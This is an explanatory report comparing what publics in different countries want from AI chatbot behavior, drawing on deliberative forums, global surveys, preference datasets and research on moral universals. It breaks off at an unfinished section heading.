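# What publics in different countries want from AI behavior, and where they agree and differ

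## How publics in different countries were asked what AI should do

Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT have to decide how they should behave, such as whether they should keep reminding users that they are machines, which sources they should rely on, and whether they may joke about things that offend some people. A small number of firms make these decisions for users all over the world. Since 2023, some of those firms, along with universities and nonprofits, have put such questions to members of the public in many countries. The projects differ a good deal in whom they recruited and what they asked people to do, which limits comparisons between countries.

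### Norms and attitudes

Most polls about AI measure attitudes, such as whether people feel hopeful or worried and whether they expect to gain or lose. A behavior norm, by contrast, states what an AI system should or should not do in its answers, for example "A chatbot should tell users that it is a machine."

Two large sets of results from September 2026 cover only attitudes toward AI. The polling company Gallup, working with Microsoft, interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, in the first part of a study that will cover 140. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported for Gallup that optimism outweighed concern, though worry was high in Western countries. On average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, according to Cave, in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll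 finds*. Negative feelings were more common than positive ones only in Egypt, Palestine and the United States. People were more hopeful for themselves than for their countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 countries, but most expected it to benefit their country in only 18.

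The share of people expecting AI to make daily life better was highest in China and Vietnam, at more than 90%. Press accounts conflict on the United States. Cave reports that 36% of Americans see AI as mostly helpful rather than harmful. Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a Mexican newspaper report, gives 36% as the share who answered negatively when Gallup asked whether AI would help people in their country. Either way, the positive share in the United States is far below China's, since 36% negative answers leave at most 64% positive ones.

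The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, got more pessimistic results. It surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026 and ran two separate surveys in the United States (*What do young people around the world think about AI?*, 2026). In the median country, 37% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 41% were equally concerned and excited (*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. In 34 of the 37 countries, people tended to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rather than more.

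Part of the contrast probably comes from how the questions were worded. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while Gallup asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion, so people could report both excitement and worry. At least 13% of respondents must have done so, because Gallup's two averages add up to 113%. Gallup also counts curiosity as a positive feeling, though people can be curious about things that frighten them. The countries surveyed differ too, since Pew polled France and Germany, for which Gallup had no results yet.

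People's feelings about AI do not show how they want it to behave. Someone in Hanoi who expects AI to improve her life might or might not want a chatbot to discuss politics with her, and a worried user in Ohio might want a more cautious chatbot or a blunter one. In a forum that Meta and Stanford University held in 2023, 81.7% of Brazilian participants and 54.4% of Americans thought by the end that AI has a positive impact. Yet 75.8% in each country agreed that chatbots meant for information should favor consistent, predictable answers.

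Gallup's question on trust covers only whether AI provides accurate information, so it is less about how AI should behave than the word "trust" suggests. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Diego-Rosell as saying that trust can also involve safety, fairness and privacy. He added that a country's general level of stress may affect its answers about AI, and that Gallup's data cannot separate that stress from views of AI.

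Ordinary surveys can include questions about norms. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed people in Germany and the United States on whether developers should adjust AI systems for accuracy, for safety, to reduce bias, or to promote aspirational pictures of society. However, most of what is known about norms across countries comes from more elaborate methods.

### Four ways of asking

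A deliberative poll surveys a recruited sample twice. Between the two surveys, participants read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups and question experts. Researchers learn what people think once they have heard the arguments, which can differ sharply from what they thought before. In the 2023 forum, American support for having a chatbot identify itself in every reply fell from 33.6% to 19% over one weekend. The drawback is that a company releasing a chatbot has to deal with a public that mostly hasn't gone through this process. Participants also judge proposals that others wrote, so a concern the organizers left off the agenda will hardly show up in the results.

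Online dialogues give up some of that depth to reach more people. Participants join a single session from home, answer set questions and explain their answers in their own words. Organizers can run these sessions in dozens of countries at once and repeat them every few months to track answers over time. But after half an hour of thinking about an issue, participants may still be giving a first reaction, and organizers have no second survey to check it against.

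A preference dataset records which of several model answers people chose for the same prompt. It can capture tastes that people would never think to state as a rule, and developers can train a model on it directly. But people can choose only among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested how much this limitation matters, using PRISM, one of the most diverse open datasets of this kind. It applied four learning methods to three versions of the data to see whether they could learn preferences along the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, two axes that political scientists drew from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. Standard methods struggled, which the paper attributes to model answers being too similar. If every answer to a question about divorce leans the same way, a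 reader who would have preferred a different lean cannot choose it, and their recorded choice looks like everyone else's. The record also gives no reason for the choice, so an analyst cannot easily tell whether the reader liked an answer's values or just its brevity.

Open-ended interviews let people answer in their own words. Gallup tested its draft questions on AI with cognitive interviews, a type of open-ended interview that explores how a person understands a question and arrives at an answer. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes 48 of these interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Participants mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI confused people more than it helped them, so Gallup named common uses and familiar tools instead.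 When asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many participants refused to choose, and one in India called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore wrote separate questions for each emotion. Forty-eight interviews are too few to estimate percentages for four countries, but they can reveal that people understand a question differently than Gallup intended, which a table of percentages will not show. Gallup's questions concerned use and feelings, but the same method would work for questions about how AI should behave.

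### The Meta and Stanford forums

The most detailed evidence on norms comes from deliberative polls that Meta organized with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) documents the October 2023 poll on what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users.

Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, all of which have large numbers of Meta users. The polling firm YouGov interviewed roughly 4,000 people in each country, drawn from opt-in panels of people who have signed up to take online surveys. YouGov asked them whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions, and divided those who were into a group to invite and a control group. Both groups answered one questionnaire at the start and another after the discussions.

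The agenda had 38 proposals, which the results group under twelve questions, including how often a chatbot should say what it is, which sources and perspectives it should draw on, whether it may use a person's past conversations, how humanlike it should be, and whether people should be allowed to use it for romantic relationships. Many proposals came in graded versions. In one, chatbots would use past conversations to improve the service even if the user does not know. Another added the condition that the user is informed, and a third also let the user read and delete the history. Comparing support for the versions shows which conditions people care about. None of the twelve questions mentions religion, gender roles or criticism of a government, topics on which one might expect countries to differ most.

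Participants received background material, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. On October 28 and 29 they met in small groups by video. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not spoken, intervening when someone was uncivil and moving the group through the agenda. Toward the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a plenary session. Participants then returned to their small groups for the next topic. A total of 1,545 people took part: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. A control group of 1,108 people answered both questionnaires without deliberating. YouGov weighted the answers by age, gender, education and other factors to bring each sample closer to its country's population.

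The control group separates the effect of deliberating from the effect of everything else that happened in those weeks. If support for a proposal rose by ten points among participants and by three in the control group, the analyst would attribute seven points to the deliberation. But YouGov drew the control group also from people who had expressed interest, so the comparison cannot show how such people differ from those who declined. Chang and colleagues say that the weighted results generalize to each country's population, which is a strong claim for volunteers from opt-in panels.

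Participants deliberated only with others from their own country, in Portuguese, German, Spanish or English, and Chang and colleagues ask readers to treat the forum as four independent deliberations. Agreement among the majorities in all four countries is more impressive because the groups could not persuade one another, although the shared list of proposals may have nudged them in the same direction. Differences between countries could reflect national opinion, but also the translated wording or who took part.

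A further forum followed in October 2024, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants and a control group of 1,033, and describes the event as five independent deliberations. The forum extended the evidence well beyond Europe and the Americas. But its subject was now AI agents, systems that carry out actions on a user's behalf, and how proactive and personalized they should be, so its results can't simply be combined with those from the earlier four countries.

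### Global Dialogues and PRISM

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organizes public input on AI, runs the series of online dialogues that covers the most countries of any in this report. Its *Global Dialogues* describes the design. Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online research, supplies the participants and their demographic details. Participants deliberate for 15 to 60 minutes per session on software from the firm Remesh. The project repeats some questions in every round to track change. AI companies, governments and research groups can submit others, and the data are public.

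The Collective Intelligence Project questioned more than 6,000 people across 70 countries in seven rounds in 2025, according to its report *How the World Lives with AI*. The project calls them a representative sample of the globe, which is hard to take literally because it recruited them through an online research panel. Most of the findings it highlights are attitudes. For example, 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. A few findings come close to norms, such as one on AI for children, where 73.1% supported actively discouraging emotional attachment. The finding that 54% consider AI companions acceptable for lonely people falls somewhere in between, since it shows approval of a use of AI but not how people think the companion should behave.

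For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) asked people to react to chatbots rather than to proposals about them. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, who described themselves and stated what they wanted from a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. The participants then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 different models, about five conversations per person, and rated the replies. The researchers steered them toward value-laden and controversial subjects, where they expected people and cultures to disagree. Each rating is linked to a detailed profile of the participant, so analysts can check whether an apparent national pattern actually reflects something else, such as age or religion. The researchers matched the sample to the census only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and people who chat with a machine in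 English may not be typical of a country where few speak it.

### Four readings and the decision they bear on

The results of these projects can be interpreted in four ways, and a researcher could accept one interpretation for the results on privacy and another for those on religion.

One reading is that publics everywhere want much the same from AI. Chang and colleagues support this by stressing views that majorities held in all four countries they studied, and the Collective Intelligence Project hopes to make common priorities visible.

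Another view is that preferences follow cultural regions, so that people in historically Protestant Europe, for example, would want different things from people in the Arab world. Researchers who sort preferences by the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* does, at least take this possibility seriously.

People may instead differ mainly within countries, by politics, age, gender or temperament. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* offers some support for this, finding that ideology, gender and views on free speech shape what respondents want, though in different ways in Germany and the United States. Differences within countries would strengthen the case for adapting models to individuals, a use for which Kirk and colleagues designed their individual ratings.

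The measured differences between countries may also come from sampling and translation. Survey methodologists tend to raise this as a caution rather than a full explanation. Lau and Nugroho call comparable data on AI from over 140 countries "inherently difficult" to collect.

A company that serves one model to the world has to decide how much the model's behavior should vary among users. If publics largely agree, the company can write a single set of norms and defend it as what people everywhere want. Regional differences would favor country defaults, which are standard behaviors the company sets separately for each country. If people disagree more within countries than between them, a country default would suit many of that country's people badly, and it would be better to offer individual steerability, which lets each user change the model's behavior within fixed limits. If the differences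 come from sampling and translation, country defaults based on the present data would build the quirks of survey panels into the product, and the company should spend its money on better samples first.

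## The case that publics everywhere want much the same

Publics in different countries want much the same if majorities support and reject the same proposals and the same conditions change their minds, even if the percentages differ. The best evidence that they do comes from Meta and Stanford's 2023 forum in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

### What all four countries approved or turned down

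The results that Chang and colleagues published cover 40 items, if each alternative answer to a question counts as one. After deliberation, 21 items had majority support in all four countries, 11 fell short of a majority in all four, and 8 split them. Five of the 21 winners concern national or local organizations, or conflicts between those and international ones, and one repeats another item as a scale. The remaining fifteen were these, with the percentage in favor before and after deliberation:

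| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can read and delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
| Draw on globally recognized sources, such as the World Health Organization | 78 → 77 | 81 → 84 | 78 → 83 | 62 → 65 |
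| Draw on peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | 61 → 68 | 81 → 84 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 65 |
| Limit companionship to friendship, not romance | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
| Favor consistent, predictable answers in chatbots meant for information | 70.9 → 75.8 | 63.2 → 75.0 | 69.9 → 74.8 | 71.2 → 75.8 |
| Let users control how predictable the chatbot is | 67.6 → 69.4 | 59.1 → 70.4 | 66.2 → 71.9 | 66.5 → 75.2 |
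| Use online activity to personalize, with the user's permission | 83.9 → 83.2 | 58.6 → 58.4 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 67.7 → 70.6 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66.0 → 73.3 | 60.9 → 65.5 | 68.4 → 66.0 | 62.8 → 67.1 |
| Use emotional cues to offer support, only if the user knows | 64.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 76.3 | 57.8 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 61.3 |
| Use conversational tactics to draw out deep feelings, only if the user knows | 63.6 → 71.2 | 55.5 → 56.2 | 57.9 → 66.3 | 56.9 → 56.4 |
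| Favor standardized answers that do not rely on user data | 51.0 → 61.2 | 49.4 → 57.0 | 52.7 → 57.2 | 59.0 → 64.6 |
| Keep task-based chatbots to their task | 49.9 → 51.9 | 52.5 → 59.0 | 52.1 → 62.4 | 60.8 → 67.5 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
| Help users with human relationships only if the other person knows | 56.3 → 57.3 | 64.7 → 61.6 | 53.1 → 54.4 | 51.1 → 52.1 |

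Much of this agreement concerns disclosure. In every country, support for using past conversations was 40 to 50 points higher when the user knew about it. When the user knew, the highest and lowest countries differed by only 10 points. Support for making a chatbot as humanlike as possible was likewise 33 to 43 points higher when the user knew. Whether the user would be told predicts a participant's acceptance of either practice far better than the participant's nationality does.

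Five of the proposals that fell short everywhere show the other side of this:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let an assistant respond in ways, or on topics, that some find offensive | 45.0 → 37.3 | 33.0 → 33.3 | 38.4 → 40.7 | 42.3 → 38.3 |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
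| Use past conversations even if the user does not know | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Help users with human relationships without the other person knowing | 35.3 → 29.0 | 21.4 → 18.3 | 16.0 → 18.7 | 26.3 → 25.9 |
| Be as humanlike as possible even if the user does not know | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |

A proposal that lacked majority support did not necessarily face majority opposition, since participants could also choose a middle position or answer "do not know". Only two of these five proposals drew majority opposition in every country, and both would hide the AI's role from someone. Opposition to a humanlike chatbot that doesn't tell users it is an AI ranged from 64.2% in Brazil to 79.3% in Germany.

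Two more of the failed proposals would let chatbots draw on national or local organizations regardless of their human rights records. The last four are alternative answers to one question, how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot. They split the vote, so none reached a majority. But between 92% of participants (in Brazil) and 96% (in Germany) chose one of the three answers that involve some notice, and no more than 5% in any country thought notice unnecessary. This was the closest the forum came to unanimity, though participants disagreed about how often the notice should appear. In Brazil, 27% wanted it with every reply, compared with 6% in Spain.

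### Where the countries split

Eight items had a majority in some countries and not in others.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let an entertaining character respond in ways, or on topics, that some find offensive | 52.4 → 45.7 | 37.5 → 44.8 | 42.5 → 49.2 | 45.1 → 52.7 |
| Let all chatbots do so if users know | 56.0 → 49.7 | 41.1 → 41.9 | 47.9 → 50.8 | 44.5 → 50.7 |
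| Favor unpredictable, edgy answers in chatbots meant for amusement | 52.0 → 49.3 | 42.3 → 47.7 | 48.8 → 55.8 | 44.1 → 49.3 |
| Keep entertaining characters from answering questions outside their role | 41.6 → 47.9 | 40.8 → 48.5 | 41.3 → 56.2 | 42.7 → 58.3 |
| Design chatbots to be humanlike | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| Let users interact in any legal way they like, informed or not | 65.3 → 63.7 | 50.1 → 47.3 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 41.8 |
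| Use online activity to personalize (permission not mentioned) | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 |
| Draw perspectives from the country where the chatbot was made | 72.4 → 77.4 | 41.4 → 51.4 | 38.7 → 47.9 | 44.6 → 57.7 |

Someone arguing that publics want much the same can fairly discount the differences in the first four rows. All four countries are within about 10 points of one another there, and they fall on different sides of 50% only because they cluster around it. The differences in the last three rows are harder to discount. Brazil is at least 16 points above every other country on use within legal bounds and almost 20 above on the chatbot's country of origin. On online activity, the share of Brazilians in favor is more than twice that of Germans. Brazilians were more willing to have chatbots use their online activity with no mention of permission (65.0%) than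 Germans were with permission (58.4%). Majorities in both countries approved the version with permission, but their views on privacy differ considerably.

Among Brazilian respondents, 78.2% wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship and 63.7% wanted users free to interact with them in any legal way, so at least 42% must have favored both. These views are hard to reconcile, and neither figure alone is a reliable guide to what Brazilians want.

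Views on four proposals about offensive content were fairly consistent across countries. In every country, participants wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default and rejected letting an assistant offend. Countries split over allowing offensive content from an entertaining character or from a chatbot whose users have been warned, and participants overall divided about evenly on both. Large majorities also wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is. Someone who wants a mild default that each user can loosen could hold all of these views.

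### Whether deliberation brought the countries closer

The countries were slightly closer together after deliberation. The gap between the most and least favorable country averaged 14.4 points before deliberation and 12.6 after. It narrowed on 25 of the 40 items, widened on 14 and stayed the same on one. The number of items on which the countries split fell from 12 to 8. Four random samples of this size from a single population would typically have a gap of about 5 points by chance.

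The gaps between countries narrowed most clearly on offensive content. Brazil began as the most permissive country on all three proposals to allow it, but its support then fell by 6 to 8 points on each, while American and German support for offensive entertainment rose by more than 7. The gaps on these proposals shrank from 12–15 points to 7–9. Elsewhere the countries moved apart. On keeping entertaining characters within their role, the highest and lowest countries started 1.9 points apart and ended 10.4 points apart, after Spain and the United States moved much further than the others.

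Some of the convergence came from people who had no opinion at the start. Before deliberation, 14.1% of Germans answered "do not know" on whether informational chatbots should favor predictable answers; afterward only 2.7% did. German agreement rose by 11.8 points while disagreement barely changed, which brought Germany level with the other three countries. Participants in all four countries also read the same briefings, so the shift may partly reflect the arguments in them. These results are only modest evidence that public debate would remove national differences.

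### Accuracy and safety in other studies

Ordinary surveys also find agreement across countries on accuracy and safety. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Public Opinion on the Politics of AI Alignment*, compared 1,800 people in Germany with 1,756 in the United States and found the strongest support in both countries for these two goals. Their preprint, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the question wording and scores. In March 2024, members of online panels rated, from 1 to 7, how important four criteria were to them when choosing an AI service.

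| Criterion | Germany, mean | United States, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.29 | 5.65 |
| Efforts to find and reduce bias | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.43 | 4.55 |

The two rankings match except that Germans put safety narrowly ahead of accuracy. The ratings themselves differ more. After adjusting for age, education, gender, politics, AI use and views on free speech, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch still found that Americans scored 0.82 points higher than Germans on accuracy and 0.65 higher on bias, but only 0.26 higher on safety. The two countries did not differ reliably on positive social values. Women rated safety 0.51 points higher than men did, about twice the difference between the countries.

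The preprint attributes the higher American scores to greater exposure to AI. In Germany 26.8% of respondents never used AI, against 10.8% in the United States, and the Germans who used it least gave the lowest ratings. Ratings differed less between the two countries among frequent users. The preprint raises the possibility that national differences will shrink as use spreads, which should happen if people come to care about accuracy through using AI. But a single survey cannot show whether the use or the concern came first, and people who already care about what AI can do may use it more.

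Respondents who supported free speech more strongly rated accuracy and safety as more important, although earlier studies of social media often found that such people resisted moderation. The preprint suggests that people may not regard a chatbot's output as speech in the same sense as a social media post.

These ratings are limited evidence that the two publics want the same things, because respondents never had to choose between goals, such as accepting a less accurate answer for the sake of a safer one. Few people would call accuracy unimportant. The scores show which goals people endorse in both countries, but a company also needs to know what to do when the goals conflict.

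Open-ended answers avoid part of this problem because people have to raise accuracy themselves. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had its chatbot Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude asked them how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Unreliability, such as invented facts and fake citations, was the most common worry, at 26.7%. Jobs and the economy followed at 22.3%, and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Anthropic reports that these were the top three worries in almost every region.

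That result covers far more than the forum's four countries, but it has limits. The respondents were all Claude users who volunteered for the interview, nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe, and Claude sorted their answers. A worry about unreliability is also only indirectly a norm, though people who resent fake citations probably want chatbots not to produce them. The same users disagreed about how cautious a chatbot should be, with 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted and 10.8% that it is too permissive or agreeable.

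OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) could have tested agreement across countries more directly, but it gives no results by country. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several contentious prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, with high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. That figure is an average, so agreement may have been much lower in some countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them could read English.

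### Protecting children

There is little evidence that child protection is a universal norm, though it seems an obvious candidate. None of the forum's proposals mentions children. The most direct evidence is still the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that 73.1% of respondents worldwide favored discouraging children's emotional attachment to AI. That figure covers only one behavior, and a worldwide total cannot show whether any country disagreed.

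In Anthropic's interviews, only 3% raised harm to children and vulnerable groups. The other 97% may still care about it, because the interviewer asked adults an open question about their own values, and people often leave out what they take for granted. The figure also counts people who raised a fear, so it doesn't show what they think a chatbot should do when a 12-year-old asks about drugs. OpenAI's participants came closer to such questions by judging sexual and graphic answers, but OpenAI acknowledges that they did so without weighing children's safety. The norm of protecting children may well hold across countries, but these studies do not establish it.

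### Shared words, different demands

A more basic objection is that people can endorse the same word while wanting different things from a chatbot. In the Germany and United States survey, "safety" included preventing illegal content. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but generally protected speech in the United States, so two respondents who both rated safety a 7 could want opposite answers to the same request. The word "offensive" has the same problem in the forum, since participants did not have to agree on what offends.

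In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave. One researcher sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value came up in more than 23%.

Most people who asked for truthfulness just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who went into more detail had different ideas about how a chatbot should get at the truth. Some wanted it to collect information from all sides and leave the user to judge. Others wanted citations, reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group pointed to science or peer review. Some also asked for knowledge even if it is unpopular, including one who wanted the chatbot to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge".

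Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a glass of wine with dinner is harmful. It could list studies with conflicting results, report the judgment of health authorities, or give equal room to researchers who reject that judgment. All three answers might be true, but each would disappoint some people who asked for the truth. A company that trained its model on "truthfulness" as a single preference would be choosing among these answers without noticing.

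The depth of this disagreement is difficult to judge because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not count how many people held each idea of truth, and most people gave no definition. The sorting was also uncertain. Two people who independently coded a sample reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding does weaken the case for inferring that people share a norm because they use the same word. It does not show that nations disagree about truth, since the conflicting ideas could all be present within one country.

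Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found similar conflicts within single prompts in *CoVal*, an OpenAI study whose participants wrote and rated criteria for good answers, about 15 per prompt. One prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Under one criterion, a good answer would give arguments on both sides so that the user could reach a conclusion, while under another it would weigh the positives and negatives and reach one itself.

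### What a shared minimum would contain

People who disagree about what makes a good answer may still agree on what makes a bad one. For example, someone who wants expert consensus and someone who wants unpopular views can both object to an invented study. The PRISM answers fit this idea. Of the 729 people who mentioned truthfulness, none asked for less of it. Safety from harm drew 319 requests, 10 mixed mentions and no opposition. Opinion was more divided on sounding human, with 131 requests and 76 objections, and on guardrails, with 106 requests and 38 objections.

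These studies suggest a minimum standard for chatbots. A chatbot should not make things up, and it should say when it is unsure, which many PRISM respondents asked for without prompting. It should not conceal that it is a machine, and it should use personal data only with the user's knowledge and permission. It should decline to help with serious harm to others. It should be civil unless the user asks for something else, and it should leave people to form their own opinions. In PRISM, 265 people opposed a chatbot that pushes a view or shows bias, and 12 favored one. Special care with children belongs on the list provisionally, because there is little data on it.

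The evidence that publics share these norms is uneven. Support for disclosure and control over data comes from clear majorities in only four countries, all in Europe or the Americas. Support for honesty about facts comes from a wider range of places, but from English-speaking crowdworkers and people who already use Claude. The PRISM answers averaged 40 words, so a lack of objections may mean only that few people thought about the subject.

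Some evidence suggests that a minimum of this kind could be useful in practice. Hitzig and colleagues reduced the criteria for each prompt to about four that were highly rated and compatible with one another. For basic income, the criteria were that an answer should include evidence from real trials, give both pros and cons, discuss work incentives and not suggest that poor people are lazy. Scoring new answers against the reduced sets produced a ranking that matched the crowd's overall preferences on 76% of comparisons, against 75% for the full, conflicting sets. But Hitzig and colleagues caution that the reduced sets often reflect the dominant views in their pool, so they may leave out a minority's objections.

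A minimum would also leave many of the hardest decisions open. OpenAI's participants disagreed with the Model Spec mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The norms on the list don't settle whether a chatbot should write an erotic story, or how bluntly it should tell a user that a conspiracy theory is false.

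## Whether research on moral universals supports a global consensus

Surveys about chatbots cover a limited number of countries, and the most detailed ones cover only a handful. Research on morality in general is much broader. Anthropologists have described hundreds of societies, and psychologists have put the same moral questions to people in more than a hundred countries. If all these people share a morality, a company might base its chatbot's behavior on that morality without waiting for better polls about AI.

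### What "universal" can mean

A moral universal is a kind of conduct that all or nearly all societies studied judge good, or a ranking of values they share. For instance, people everywhere might approve of helping relatives, or rank kindness above wealth. A stronger claim is that people also apply their values in the same way, and so reach the same verdict on a particular case.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should take a job abroad when her father wants her to stay and look after her grandmother. Nearly everyone would agree that caring for a grandmother is good, and most might agree that family matters more than money. They could still disagree about whether she should go, because they differ over how much her father's wishes count or whether sending money home is a way of caring. The chatbot has to give her some answer, and people would have to agree about cases like hers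 for a company to know what that answer should be.

### Seven kinds of conduct in 60 societies

The best-known evidence that people everywhere approve of certain conduct comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019). It tested a theory called morality as cooperation, which holds that moral rules are solutions to problems that keep coming up when people live together. Two herders who want the same pasture, for example, will both do better if they divide it, or if the latecomer gives way, than if they fight. Curry et al. used game theory, the mathematics of such situations, to derive seven kinds of cooperative conduct, and predicted that people in all cultures would consider each of them good.

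They looked for counterexamples in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of detailed accounts of how different peoples live. Their 60 societies were a random sample stratified by world region. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, including some by a trained ethnographer who stayed for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven kinds of conduct as morally good or bad. They made 962 such observations, and in 961 of them the conduct was presented as good.

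| Kind of conduct | Favorable observations | Unfavorable observations | Societies with favorable evidence, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 1 | 54 |
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favors and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |

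The one exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed the thief was not intimidated, though seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good. The seven kinds of conduct also appeared about equally often in all six world regions.

The last column is much less uniform than the first two. Respect for superiors had support in 35 societies, and the paragraphs from the other 25 did not indicate whether it was considered good or bad. Limited records probably explain many of these gaps, since societies with more paragraphs tended to show more of the seven behaviors. Still, finding no society that condemns deference is a weaker result than finding that every society approves of it.

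The coding rules also made it easy to record favorable observations. A bare mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval. A coder who did not know the hypothesis agreed only moderately with the two authors who had coded the paragraphs first, scoring 0.58 out of 1. The score for dividing disputed resources was 0.14, mainly because the outside coder had included any kind of sharing. They then discussed their differences until they agreed. All their disagreements were about whether a paragraph counted as evidence, not whether it was favorable or unfavorable, so the direction of the result is more secure than the counts.

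Ethnographies also have weaknesses as data. Half of the sources date from 1967 or earlier, so they often describe how people lived and judged generations ago. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods across 15 cultures, criticizes databases coded from ethnographies for systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples of societies and outdated coding schemes. The criticism is aimed at research on religion, but the concern about gaps clearly applies to the moral data as well. The stratified sample of 60 societies partly addresses the concern about sampling.

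In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the test to 256 societies by having software count words associated with each kind of conduct, such as "clan" for family and "ownership" for property. They concluded that most of the seven morals are present in most societies. This method is much cruder than having people read the texts. The software picked out 110 of the 138 paragraphs that human coders had marked as being about family values, but it also flagged 469 that they had not marked. It found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while human coders found it in 15%. Counting a word like "clan" also shows only that family was mentioned, not what anyone thought of it.

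Some passages that Alfano and colleagues later read themselves are stronger evidence against the theory than anything in the first study. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San of Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. One account of the Navajo says that they insist on repaying every debt, and another says that they have no idea of a duty to return a favor. Alfano and his coauthors think such cases show values competing with one another rather than a society rejecting one of them. This is a reasonable explanation for the several peoples who admire a daring thief, since courage is also on the theory's list of values. But it does not explain the Navajo accounts, in which two observers seem to have described the same people in opposite ways.

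The list of seven may also leave out much of morality. In a comment published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom doubted that rules about sex and the treatment of the dead had much to do with cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review of research in this field, also criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust and ideas of purity. Curry and colleagues replied that many sexual rules may turn out to be cooperative, but offered this as a hypothesis for others to test. The omission matters for chatbots because sexual content was one of the main subjects on which OpenAI's participants disagreed with the company's rules.

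### A shared ranking of values

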